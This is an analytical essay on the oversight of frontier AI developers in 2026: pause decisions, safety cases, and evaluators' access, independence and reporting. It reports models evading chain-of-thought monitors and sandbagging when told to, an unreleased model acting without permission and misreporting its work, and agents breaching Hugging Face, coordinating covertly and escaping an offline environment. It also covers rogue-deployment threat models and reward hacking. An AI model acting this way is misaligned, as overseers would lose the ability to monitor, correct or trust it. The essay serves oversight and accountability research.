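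OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, also acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Developers monitor a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers or acts. When OpenAI's testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform in evaluations undetected and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI released it because the model did these things mostly when instructed to and was otherwise better behaved. That reasoning may be right, but OpenAI had not set a limit in advance on how hard the model could be to monitor, even though monitoring was one of the safeguards the release depended on.

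### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

The decision on the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, did not depend on a capability threshold. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* describes internal tests in which the model acted without asking permission and did not honestly report what it had and hadn't done.

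*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, on a trade-off. According to Mint, the new model was less "lazy" when a task became difficult. An agent that keeps working through difficulty can also do things the user didn't authorise. OpenAI held the model back even though customers would probably have noticed the improvement and paid for it. Of the three decisions, this is the clearest case of a test stopping a product.

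It is also the hardest one for an outsider to check against a rule. The 2025 framework treats alignment as one possible safeguard and sets no minimum alignment score that a model must meet before OpenAI can release it. The "bar" that GPT-6.1 missed came from internal criteria or from the judgement of Jain and her colleagues.

In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the system card, which reports that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 partly for misreporting its work, and it released GPT-6.2 with a regression in the same area. The second fault may have been much smaller, but unless OpenAI publishes its cut-off, nobody outside the company can tell why it withheld one model and released the other. GPT-6.2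 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, so its alignment scores are less reassuring than they look. Mowshowitz takes similar scores under those conditions as evidence that alignment got worse.

The same model was OpenAI's first external release at the High level for AI self-improvement, which means roughly that it helps each of the company's researchers as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. The framework's table requires only stronger security controls at that level.

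### What tests, incidents and pressure each triggered

OpenAI took several other safety measures in the same months, but not all of them can be credited to evaluations. The table sorts the main ones by the reason the company gave.

| OpenAI's action in 2026 | Reason OpenAI gave |
|---|---|
| Treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High (February) | Tests could not rule out the threshold |
| Stopped research runs that could execute code or reach the internet (July) | Its agents' breach of Hugging Face |
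| Extended monitoring to all tool use by Astra (August) | Astra's cyber tests |
| Paused some frontier training for two weeks (announced August) | The breach and, in one account, Astra's tests |
| Limited Astra's strongest cyber features (September) | The Critical designation |
| Paused training and tool use for its most capable models (September) | An agent's escape from a training environment |
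| Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Alignment tests |
| Gave four outside evaluators deep access (November) | Independent scrutiny, including its White House Accord commitments |

OpenAI has explained the two-week pause in two ways. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to both the breach and the first evidence about Astra. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, the company described the pause as following the breach. The breach was probably the main cause, since it exposed weaknesses in the systems where OpenAI trained its models and the company spent the pause repairing them. But the Astra results would have made it harder to resume quickly.

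A written commitment to act on a result is of little use if staff don't, or can't, carry it out in time. The later pause, which was unrelated to GPT-6.1, may be an example. On 20 September, an agent built on another research model exploited a network flaw and reached a public chatbot from an environment that was supposed to be offline. Mint reports that monitors raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. A month earlier, the company had said that when staff received one of its most serious alerts, they should pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If this alert belonged to that class, staff took far longer than the rule allowed.

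It is harder to tell how much outside pressure contributed. Around the time OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, its agents' intrusions into government websites were in the news, and Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop it from training new models without independent oversight. Jain mentioned neither in her explanation, and the faults she described are specific enough to be the real reason. OpenAI might still have tolerated them under less pressure. The pressure is explicit in the case of the outside evaluators, because ITPro reported that OpenAI itself linked their work to the accord.

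OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with its models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The company has also been moving the decision point earlier, from release to training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day it confirmed the GPT-6.1 decision, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's stated aspiration is for this documentation to be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power.

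By November, it had built part of the idea into its software. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes a system called Control Room that checks whether each research job may continue before a model produces more output. Every job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case, and output ends within 35 seconds of a stop order. This removes some discretion from the last step, because a researcher can't carry on after a stop order. Most of the discretion now lies in deciding how good a safety case must be to win approval, which Control Room does not settle.

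### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

Anthropic's earlier policies committed it to pause if a model reached a threshold before the company had the matching safeguards. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on published Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that outsiders can use to measure the company's progress.

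Anthropic's main reason was that if it stopped while its competitors continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. The company also argued that its thresholds were less clear than it had hoped, because tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed them. Some of the protections required at the highest levels, such as security against a determined state, seemed out of reach for one company acting alone.

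Chris Painter of METR, who had read an early draft, told *Time* that the change was understandable but a bad sign about the world's readiness for AI risks. He worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. The change also gives evaluators less leverage. Under the old rule, an evaluator who showed that a model had crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards could demand a specific action. Under the new one, the company can accept the finding, discuss it in a Risk Report and continue because a rival is close behind. In a tight race, every leading developer could use that condition to continue at the same time.

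Anthropic's defenders can reply that a promise the company would not have kept was worth little, and that changing it openly was better than stretching the definition of a threshold until no model crossed it. That is a fair point, given the discretion OpenAI's framework allows. But it is a better defense of Anthropic's honesty than of the new rule, which still gives outside findings less force than the old one did.

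Neither company's pauses in 2026 followed directly from a published threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and described the decision as independent of any safety incidents. A company can evidently pause without having pledged to, but outsiders then can't predict when it will pause or hold it to a commitment if it doesn't.

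Common rules would address Anthropic's argument about competition. At the end of November, OpenAI's leaders proposed that every developer be required to prove its safeguards adequate before a model crosses each of a series of agreed thresholds. They want the criteria for the first threshold to focus on whether developers can still monitor the model, which had become harder with Astra. InfoCom reports that the proposal would measure capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that different companies' perplexity values are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's own figures, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce the thresholds.

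### When the results arrive

All of these rules work only if someone has the result before the decision. The August tests could change how OpenAI trained and contained Astra, and the September tests could stop GPT-6.1. After a release, a developer can add a safeguard or restrict access, but withdrawing a product means taking it away from paying customers. A developer that has published the weights can't withdraw the model.

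In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its newest models, down from months previously. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the paper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 as an experimental release and published a short model card about three weeks later. Google may well have finished its own tests before releasing the model, but outsiders could not know that, and anything they noticed in the card came too late to affect the launch.

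Practice has improved since then, at least in how soon developers publish results. OpenAI published Astra's system card on the day of release and some of the main results two days earlier. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report no later than the deployment of a new frontier model. A three-week delay like Google's would now risk breaking that law, although a company might argue that an experimental release does not count as deployment.

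OpenAI's framework has no comparable guarantee of a minimum testing period for outside testers. The company released Astra only 27 days after its first warning about the model, and in that time it also had to strengthen its safeguards and retest them. AISI tested a pre-release version, so OpenAI could have seen the results before deciding whether to release the model. The 29.2% figure became public on 28 September, 25 days after the launch, when customers already had the product. It could still inform Astra's safeguards and the plans for later models.

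An evaluator needs to know when the developer's safety panel will meet as well as when the model will launch. A partial result that reaches the panel in time, with its limits stated, can influence the panel's decision more than a complete report that arrives a month later.

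## Getting access and keeping independence

An evaluator can test a released model like any other customer. But it needs the developer's cooperation to deliver results before release or to study how the developer uses its models internally, and the two sides must agree on terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* observes that these terms are usually set in individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. Each term also limits what the evaluator can truthfully claim.

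### Which version of the model

Evaluators who can test only the version customers will use, with its safeguards on, can report what a user might obtain from the model. They can't say what it could do if the safeguards failed, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model is able to do the task. Tests on a version without safeguards can measure that ability, but not the risk from the public product. Evaluators with access to both versions can run the same tests on each and estimate how much protection the safeguards add, which a developer's safety panel needs to know before a release.

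Some developers also share the model's raw chain of thought, so evaluators can report the reasoning behind an action as well as the action. Evaluators can use checkpoints, the versions a developer saves during training, to support claims about how a tendency arose. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* cites a study of OpenAI's o3 in which the model's explicit mentions of being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20% during one kind of training. The paper also warns that a model may scheme visibly midway through training and later stop putting that reasoning into words. An evaluator who sees only the finished model can report finding no sign of scheming, but can't tell whether earlier versions showed any.

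### Documents, staff and time

Testing a model shows how it behaves, but not whether its developer would notice bad behaviour and stop it. To judge that, evaluators need access to internal documents, staff and working systems. Documents show what the developer's rules require and what its own tests found. Staff can say whether people follow those rules, and direct tests of a monitoring system show whether it works. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends combining all three, since an incident log can contradict a policy and an engineer can explain a gap in the log. Even with this access, evaluators may miss things because employees may censor themselves in front of outsiders or move sensitive discussions to channels the outsiders can't see.

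The time available determines how much of this evaluators can check. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, shows in unusual detail what investigators gained from extra days. OpenAI planned a two-day visit, then invited the investigators back twice, for six days in total. They began with about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. On the third visit they received 1,196, selected by a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board for coordinating the attack. They learned only then that a term they had taken for a phase of a joint project was the name of an agent.

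The larger set also let the investigators estimate how much of the board's activity their data covered. They drew 100 messages from the board at random, looked for the transcript that had produced each one, and estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. After two days, they could only have described a sample that OpenAI had chosen.

### Payment, confidentiality and the final text

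As a matter of policy, METR takes no payment from a developer for an independent assessment, but it accepts free use of the developer's models, including roughly $400,000 worth at OpenAI. It can afford this policy because of its donors, who committed around $71 million over six months in 2026, according to METR. An evaluator without such backing may have to charge. The AI Evaluator Forum, which has set minimum conditions for embedded work, rules out significant commercial ties to the developer and payments that depend on the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* also calls for standard terms, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and for cooling-off periods when people move between auditing and industry. An evaluator that accepts no money still depends on the developer for future access.

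A confidentiality agreement lets evaluators read material they may not publish, so readers have to take part of the argument on trust. Evaluators can still reach unfavorable conclusions when they rely on such material. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) drew on non-public materials and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low catastrophic risk. Anthropic also showed METR an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and then revised it. METR (2026) reviewed both versions and promised an updated review if the public text changed in a way that affected its opinions. Without such a promise, a developer could change the text after the review and still cite the evaluator's approval.

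Developers often keep a right to redact as well. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the Hugging Face report except an agreed outline of the scope and terms. METR's private version contained over 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version and had part of one agent's name removed. METR states on the first page that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. A statement like this is worth negotiating for because readers otherwise can't tell a trivial deletion from a serious one, though they still have to trust the evaluator's view of what was important.

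The right to publish matters most, because without it a developer can filter the results. If a developer commissions ten assessments and blocks the three that went badly, the public sees only the seven good results, which are misleading as a group even if each is accurate.

### Three depths of access

These terms tend to come in bundles, depending on how far into the company the evaluator goes.

| Access | What evaluators work with | What they can claim | What they can't establish |
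|---|---|---|---|
| External interface | The model's responses to their tests | What the model did under stated conditions | How the developer uses and monitors it internally |
| Review of non-public information | Internal models, raw reasoning, company records and answers | Whether the available evidence supports a judgement about the company's risk | Whether the records match the systems in use |
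| Embedded assessment | Live systems, staff and documents, with employee-like access | Whether a particular safeguard works in practice | Anything outside the agreed scope, or after they leave |

Most outside evaluations have used an external interface. This takes relatively little effort from both sides and suits questions such as whether a model can help with a cyberattack. But it doesn't show what a company's own agents could do inside the company, where some of the most serious incidents of 2026 began.

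METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) used the second kind of access to study that risk at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR mainly asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make it highly robust against the company's efforts to find it and shut it down.

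The second half of that conclusion is more unusual, since tests of a model alone seldom justify an upper limit on risk. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the breadth of the analysis and the depth of access allowed METR to set this limit and to omit caveats that earlier projects had needed. METR could combine the models' weak results on tasks requiring stealth or strategic judgement with evidence about the companies' monitoring. The limit applied only to February and March, and METR expected it to weaken considerably within months.

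METR didn't need the companies' approval to publish the report, and sent them a draft a week beforehand as notice. But it did make large concessions. Any participant could withdraw silently before approving the use of its non-public information, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and left. Participants could also redact or anonymise their information, and METR flagged only the deletions it judged highly relevant to the conclusions about risk. METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. The report is therefore better evidence about the risk across the four companies than about which of them was most careless, and would be little help to a customer or regulator trying to choose between them.

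### Three weeks at Anthropic

In March 2026, one METR staff member worked inside Anthropic for three weeks to test part of the company's system for monitoring its own agents. An Anthropic staff member had proposed the collaboration. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* calls the project the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems.

The METR researcher found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. METR judged that at least one would have been very hard to notice without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure, which is good evidence that the deeper access helped. It also judged that current models would find it very hard to defeat the monitors. Readers need both findings because a skilled human with time and inside access is harder to stop than the agents the system was monitoring at the time.

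Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious findings from the pilot. The results also informed METR's judgement, in the *Frontier Risk Report*, about whether an agent's attempt could succeed. But only one person did the examination, which covered a subset of the systems, and METR and Anthropic made only tentative plans for a follow-up. METR's public account describes no formal way to escalate a finding if Anthropic had declined to fix it. The arrangement relied on Anthropic's good faith, which seems to have been enough in this case.

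### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research investigated why the agents had done so and how they had worked together. On 29 July, OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, on topics such as the models involved, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning and their attempts at concealment. OpenAI asked for the seventh question, whether the benchmark's design had contributed.

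The omissions mattered at least as much to anyone deciding whether OpenAI was now safe. The investigators were not to assess the company's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs. They were also not to ask whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern or how training had produced it. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although the agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July.

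About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that the investigators couldn't query. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. OpenAI may have had good safety reasons for this, but it ruled out the most informative experiment, changing the agents' circumstances to see whether they still attacked. METR could report the reasons in the agents' transcripts but couldn't test what would have stopped them.

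Another problem was that three people could not read all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is roughly a word or part of one). They delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the attacking agents. The model made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR found no case of the model lying but was not confident it would have noticed one. A future agreement could reduce this risk by giving investigators more time and a choice of models from other developers.

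METR knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. It acknowledged that this had affected decisions during drafting and redaction, but it stood by its substantive conclusions.

The investigation still corrected the public account of the breach. Many news reports had described it as an attempt to steal the answers to a test, but METR found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. A company that believed the first version might only guard the answers better. The investigation's effect on OpenAI is less clear. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) lists improvements that OpenAI says it made to its monitoring and to the isolation of models under test. OpenAI based its own report partly on METR's work, but METR did not see that report before publication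 and had no mandate to check the repairs. The evidence for the improvements is therefore OpenAI's own account, and the breach alone would have given the company reason to make these changes.

### Quarterly reports, narrow redaction and escalation

Both pilots were temporary, and developers change their internal systems constantly. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which Jacob Charnock and colleagues published in September 2026, therefore recommends that evaluators be present continuously. At a minimum, they would examine how a developer monitors its internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models stay aligned throughout training and use. Evaluators would have the same access as employees who do similar work, and a developer that refused a request would have to give a specific reason.

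The paper cites precedents from other industries. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant, and a federal bank regulator keeps staff permanently at the largest banks. These cases show that a company can operate with inspectors on site. They are weaker evidence that inspectors would be equally independent under a voluntary arrangement, because the company could ask them to leave, which a nuclear plant's operator can't do.

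Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter, with their evidence, the limits of their work and any recommendations the developer had not yet addressed. Developers could correct factual errors and redact narrow classes of sensitive information. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed allowing redactions of information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party. He would not let a company remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. "Commercially sensitive" could cover a great deal, since an embarrassing safety failure may also drive away customers. The main protection against a broad reading is the evaluator's right to say that a redaction affects the conclusions.

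Quarterly reports can also be too slow. GPT-6 Astra's whole cycle of warning, repair and release would have fit between two of them. Evaluators therefore need a private way to reach someone who can act sooner. The paper proposes that each developer name a senior employee who must review the findings and oversee the response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. As the practice matures, evaluators would take the most serious unresolved cases to a government body. The developer would also publish which recommendations it accepts and a plan for carrying them out, then report on its progress. This would give outsiders much of the evidence they now lack when they try to connect a change to a finding.

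Of these proposals, giving evaluators access to the board would probably influence decisions most, because they could raise their concerns there when the staff they work with disagree with them. The company would still make the decisions.

### How much assurance a report provides

Two assessments can both be described as independent but justify very different amounts of confidence. In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* to show the difference. Auditors at the lower levels rely heavily on information from the company, and their conclusions mainly cover a particular system. At higher levels, they take less on trust and examine the company as a whole.

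The paper describes level 1 as the best practice in AI at the time and recommends it as a baseline for frontier developers. Level 2, which the paper sets as a near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader view of its risks. At level 4, auditors could rule out materially significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, and the paper calls for research to make them so.

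The 2026 engagements don't fit neatly on this scale. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* had the company-wide view of level 2 but depended on what participants chose to share. The OpenAI investigation went deeper into one incident. METR saw no sign that the transcripts had been redacted, but it had to accept OpenAI's assurance that they hadn't. Neither project could have ruled out deliberate deception by a company. When a system card mentions an "independent assessment", readers need to know which statements the assessors checked and which they accepted.

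The levels could also keep people from relying on outdated results. Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. A finding about an agent's permissions, for example, would expire when the developer gave the agent new tools. Several of them work for organisations that could sell or carry out such audits, so they have an interest in the idea. Making findings expire is still a sound proposal, since anyone can check whether the stated conditions hold.

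### Developers' reasons for caution

Security is the most obvious concern about giving outsiders access, and it is partly a reason to have them work on the developer's premises. A remote evaluator needs credentials that attackers can steal, while an evaluator on site can use the company's own devices under supervision. The threat to evaluators is realistic. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole a key to its account for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. But an evaluator can't easily pursue a suspicion that the developer would prefer to leave alone if the developer owns the laptop, logs every search and inspects the notes before they leave the building.

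Intellectual property is harder to protect. An evaluator who works in a developer's office for months overhears conversations and learns how engineers approach problems, and the developer can't redact what the evaluator remembers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests separating evaluators from unrelated work and barring them from joining a competitor for a period after they leave. It argues that with strong enough restrictions, an evaluator might in some respects pose less risk than an employee, who may be free to move directly to a rival. Such restrictions address the fear of leaks well, but they make evaluators harder to recruit in a field with few qualified people.

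A better contract can reduce the legal risk but not eliminate it. In the United States, a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. An AI developer could face the same demand for an evaluator's private findings. California's lawyers, for example, might well want METR's longer private report on the Hugging Face breach for the state's lawsuit against OpenAI. An agreement can require evaluators to warn the developer of such a demand, where the law allows, and to ask the court for confidential treatment, but the court may refuse.

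While assessments remain voluntary, this unfairly disadvantages developers that agree to them. An assessment produces evidence that others can use against the developer, and a developer that refuses has less to hand over. The paper concedes this but argues that developers will largely have to bear the risk, because an assessment that could never uncover anything damaging would give no assurance. The argument is right about the public interest, but it gives a company's lawyers little reason to agree to an assessment. A legal duty that applied to every frontier developer would at least remove the advantage of refusing.

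Evaluators need legal protection too. The paper recommends a safe harbour, meaning the developer promises not to sue over good-faith work within the agreed scope. It also recommends preserving any whistleblowing rights the evaluators have. Without these terms, an evaluator may narrow a test or soften its report to avoid a legal dispute it can't afford.

### The pledges to embed evaluators

In September 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to host an outside review team with ongoing access. He promised the team desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then committed OpenAI to giving independent evaluators employee-like access.

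OpenAI has partly kept its pledge. On 22 October, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for detecting misaligned behaviour by its internal agents. They found several new weaknesses. The test may have been arranged before Altman's pledge, but it was the kind of assessment he had promised. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators, including the one for Apollo Research's four-month stay. These engagements go well beyond the six days in summer, but they are not a permanent presence.

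It is unclear whether Anthropic has set up its promised team. Between the pledge and early November, METR published a pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 and reviews of two sections of Anthropic's latest risk report. METR's list of publications includes no new embedded assessment at Anthropic since the March pilot. Another organisation may be doing the work, or a team may have started without an announcement. Anthropic could clarify this by naming the evaluators and publishing their start date and terms. If a team began work when Amodei made his pledge, its first public report would be due by mid-December on the quarterly schedule that Charnock and colleagues recommend.

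## Writing findings that readers can check and use

Even an evaluator with excellent access can publish a result that misleads readers. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its new model o3 scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses, the same score as the older o1. OpenAI had used an easy format in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio, which created the test, later asked both models to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader who saw only OpenAI's result might have concluded that o3 would be no more help than o1 in a virology lab.

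*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) uses this case to show why a report should explain its choice of method. OpenAI named the format but did not warn that it might hide a difference between two strong models. Choosing that format was defensible, because SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method.

Before acting on a finding, a reader needs to know what the evaluator tested, how hard they tried to bring out the capability, and how the result compares with how people or earlier models performed. The report should also state the uncertainty, any conflicts of interest, the conclusion, and what result would have changed that conclusion.

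### Which system the evaluator tested

A model's name doesn't identify what an evaluator tested, since the same model can run with different reasoning settings, tools and safeguards. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic evaluations, proposes that journals reject a paper without review unless it states the specific model version, how that version's capability tier fits the paper's claims and, where relevant, the reasoning mode. The capability tier matters because a test of a weak model can't support a claim about the best models available.

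The evaluator SecureBio set a good example in its 2026 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It tested two pre-release checkpoints between 2 and 9 April, and stated which one it used for the question-and-answer tests and that OpenAI had switched off the filter for biological content. Readers can therefore tell that the scores don't describe the finished product. A developer can go further by confirming that it ran its last safety tests on the version it released, so that readers can rule out changes from later training. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records at least one case of a developer confirming this.

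### Results with and without safeguards

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should publish results for the model both with and without its safeguards, because each combination of results calls for a different response.

| Without safeguards | With safeguards | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
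| No dangerous ability found | Refuses dangerous requests | Can probably release it, even with open weights |
| No dangerous ability found | Often complies | May release it, but needs better safeguards for later models |
| Dangerous ability found | Refuses dangerous requests | May offer restricted access, but must protect the weights |
| Dangerous ability found | Often complies | Should not release it in any form until the safeguards improve |

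The researchers tried this on four models from 2024. They had no versions of the models without safeguards, so they estimated dangerous knowledge from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that the models rarely refused. They then turned some of the questions into 39 openly dangerous requests and measured how often each model complied. GPT-4o and o1 both scored between 70% and 75% on knowledge, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with 10–15%. A reader who saw only the knowledge scores would have treated the two models alike.

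The results alone still don't determine what a developer should do. If 60% on the chemistry questions is unacceptably high, GPT-4o needed stronger safeguards before any release. If scores up to 80% are acceptable, OpenAI could have released all four models if they had been its own. Bowen and colleagues chose both limits only for illustration, but the example shows that developers need a threshold even when they have a second measurement.

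Of the company reports reviewed, only OpenAI's report on o1 gave detailed results both with and without safeguards. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its models but didn't say how often it refused. Google tested Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards, and Meta summed up its chemical and biological tests of Llama 3.1 in one vague sentence.

Tests can't prove that a model is unable to help build a weapon, so evidence about its safeguards remains useful even if a developer objects that inability alone would justify release. Refusal rates also help show whether the same methods are likely to work on a more capable successor. A better objection is that a version created without safeguards could be stolen. Bowen and colleagues answer that companies can secure it and share smaller details with a government institute in confidence. They also acknowledge that their proposal mainly addresses misuse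 and offers limited insight into a model that deceives its evaluators.

Reports also need to define "without safeguards". OpenAI had turned off the content filter for SecureBio, but GPT-5.5 still refused many requests because of its training. On a set of protein design tasks, it refused so often that SecureBio could conclude little about its ability. Some of these refusals had little effect because the model suggested a harmless alternative and then supplied much of what the original task required. Counting every refusal as protection would overstate the model's safety, and scoring every refusal as a failure would understate its ability, so SecureBio gave results both for all attempts and for only those without a refusal.

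Safeguards can also change after the test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that Anthropic can retune the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 at any time, so a score measured with them on may no longer apply after a change. Evaluators should therefore report the test date with any such score.

### Human and earlier-model baselines

A score of 60% could be alarming or trivial, depending on how a trained person would score. In its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google compared the model only with earlier Gemini models on six chemical and biological tests. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores, the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. The experts had taken a harder version of one test, so that comparison makes the model look better than it should.

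Expert baselines are becoming less informative as models improve. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds that models now clearly exceed experts on most of the public multiple-choice tests, though in early 2023 they mostly scored below the experts. A developer's safety panel learns little from another score above the expert baseline. It would learn more from tasks that resemble an attacker's work and that experts also attempt.

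The report should also describe the people whose scores make up the baseline. SecureBio placed GPT-5.5 in the 100th percentile of experts on all four of its question sets, but many experts had answered only some of the questions. On one set, the only person who scored higher than the model had answered two questions.

Comparisons with earlier models show only how capabilities have changed. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic calls them its strongest models yet at cyber tasks and reports that they meet or exceed the performance of Mythos 5. Readers can conclude that the existing safeguards must now restrain a more capable model, but they need other evidence to judge whether those safeguards are good enough.

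### Effort and cheating

A test result also depends on the token budget and number of attempts the evaluator allows. In a cyberattack test by AISI, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. The score on Google DeepMind's only test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that evaluators may give a model less computing power, fewer attempts or weaker tools than its users will have, which limits confidence in the results.

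OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators match the effort to the claim. To support a claim about the most a model can do, they should use the best credible scaffolding and a realistic budget. To compare two models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same. To claim that safeguards hold, they should attack the safeguards as hard as the assumed attacker would. AISI did this with GPT-5.5 by using Codex to build a tool that reused a jailbreak throughout a conversation. The jailbreak worked across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied.

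The playbook also recommends that evaluators report the expected cost per success where they can measure repeated attempts. If a model succeeds in 2% of attempts and each attempt costs $50, an attacker who can keep trying would pay about $2,500 per success. A criminal group might consider that cheap, even though the 2% success rate would look reassuring on its own.

Evaluators should also check whether a model succeeded by cheating. METR at first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person roughly 13 hours. After human reviewers excluded successes that relied on reward hacking, the estimate fell to about six hours. *Five Things* (2026) reports that METR declined to call any of its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol a robust measurement, and adds that nobody had set clear rules for what counts as cheating. That caveat is more useful to readers than a precise number that depends on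 an unsettled rule.

Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform. The test implied that high scores might lead the developer to remove knowledge from the model or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of these samples its reasoning showed clear signs of recognising an alignment test, compared with none of the control samples. Apollo reported both results, so readers can see why the correct answers are weak evidence that the model wouldn't underperform outside a test.

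The playbook is sound on method, but OpenAI wrote it and is one of the companies these evaluators assess. OpenAI asks them to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own product, which is sensible for OpenAI's models but would be a questionable standard for other companies' models. The playbook's closing list of what standards should require covers the claim, tasks, system, budget, elicitation and validity checks, but not who paid the evaluator or who could edit the report. The playbook also leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment.

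### A worked example

The following example is invented. A developer's framework requires stronger safeguards once a model succeeds at a dangerous task at least 20% of the time. An evaluator runs 100 trials, and the model succeeds in 18. The weak version of the finding reads:

> The model succeeded in 18% of trials, which is below the 20% threshold. It does not have the capability of concern.

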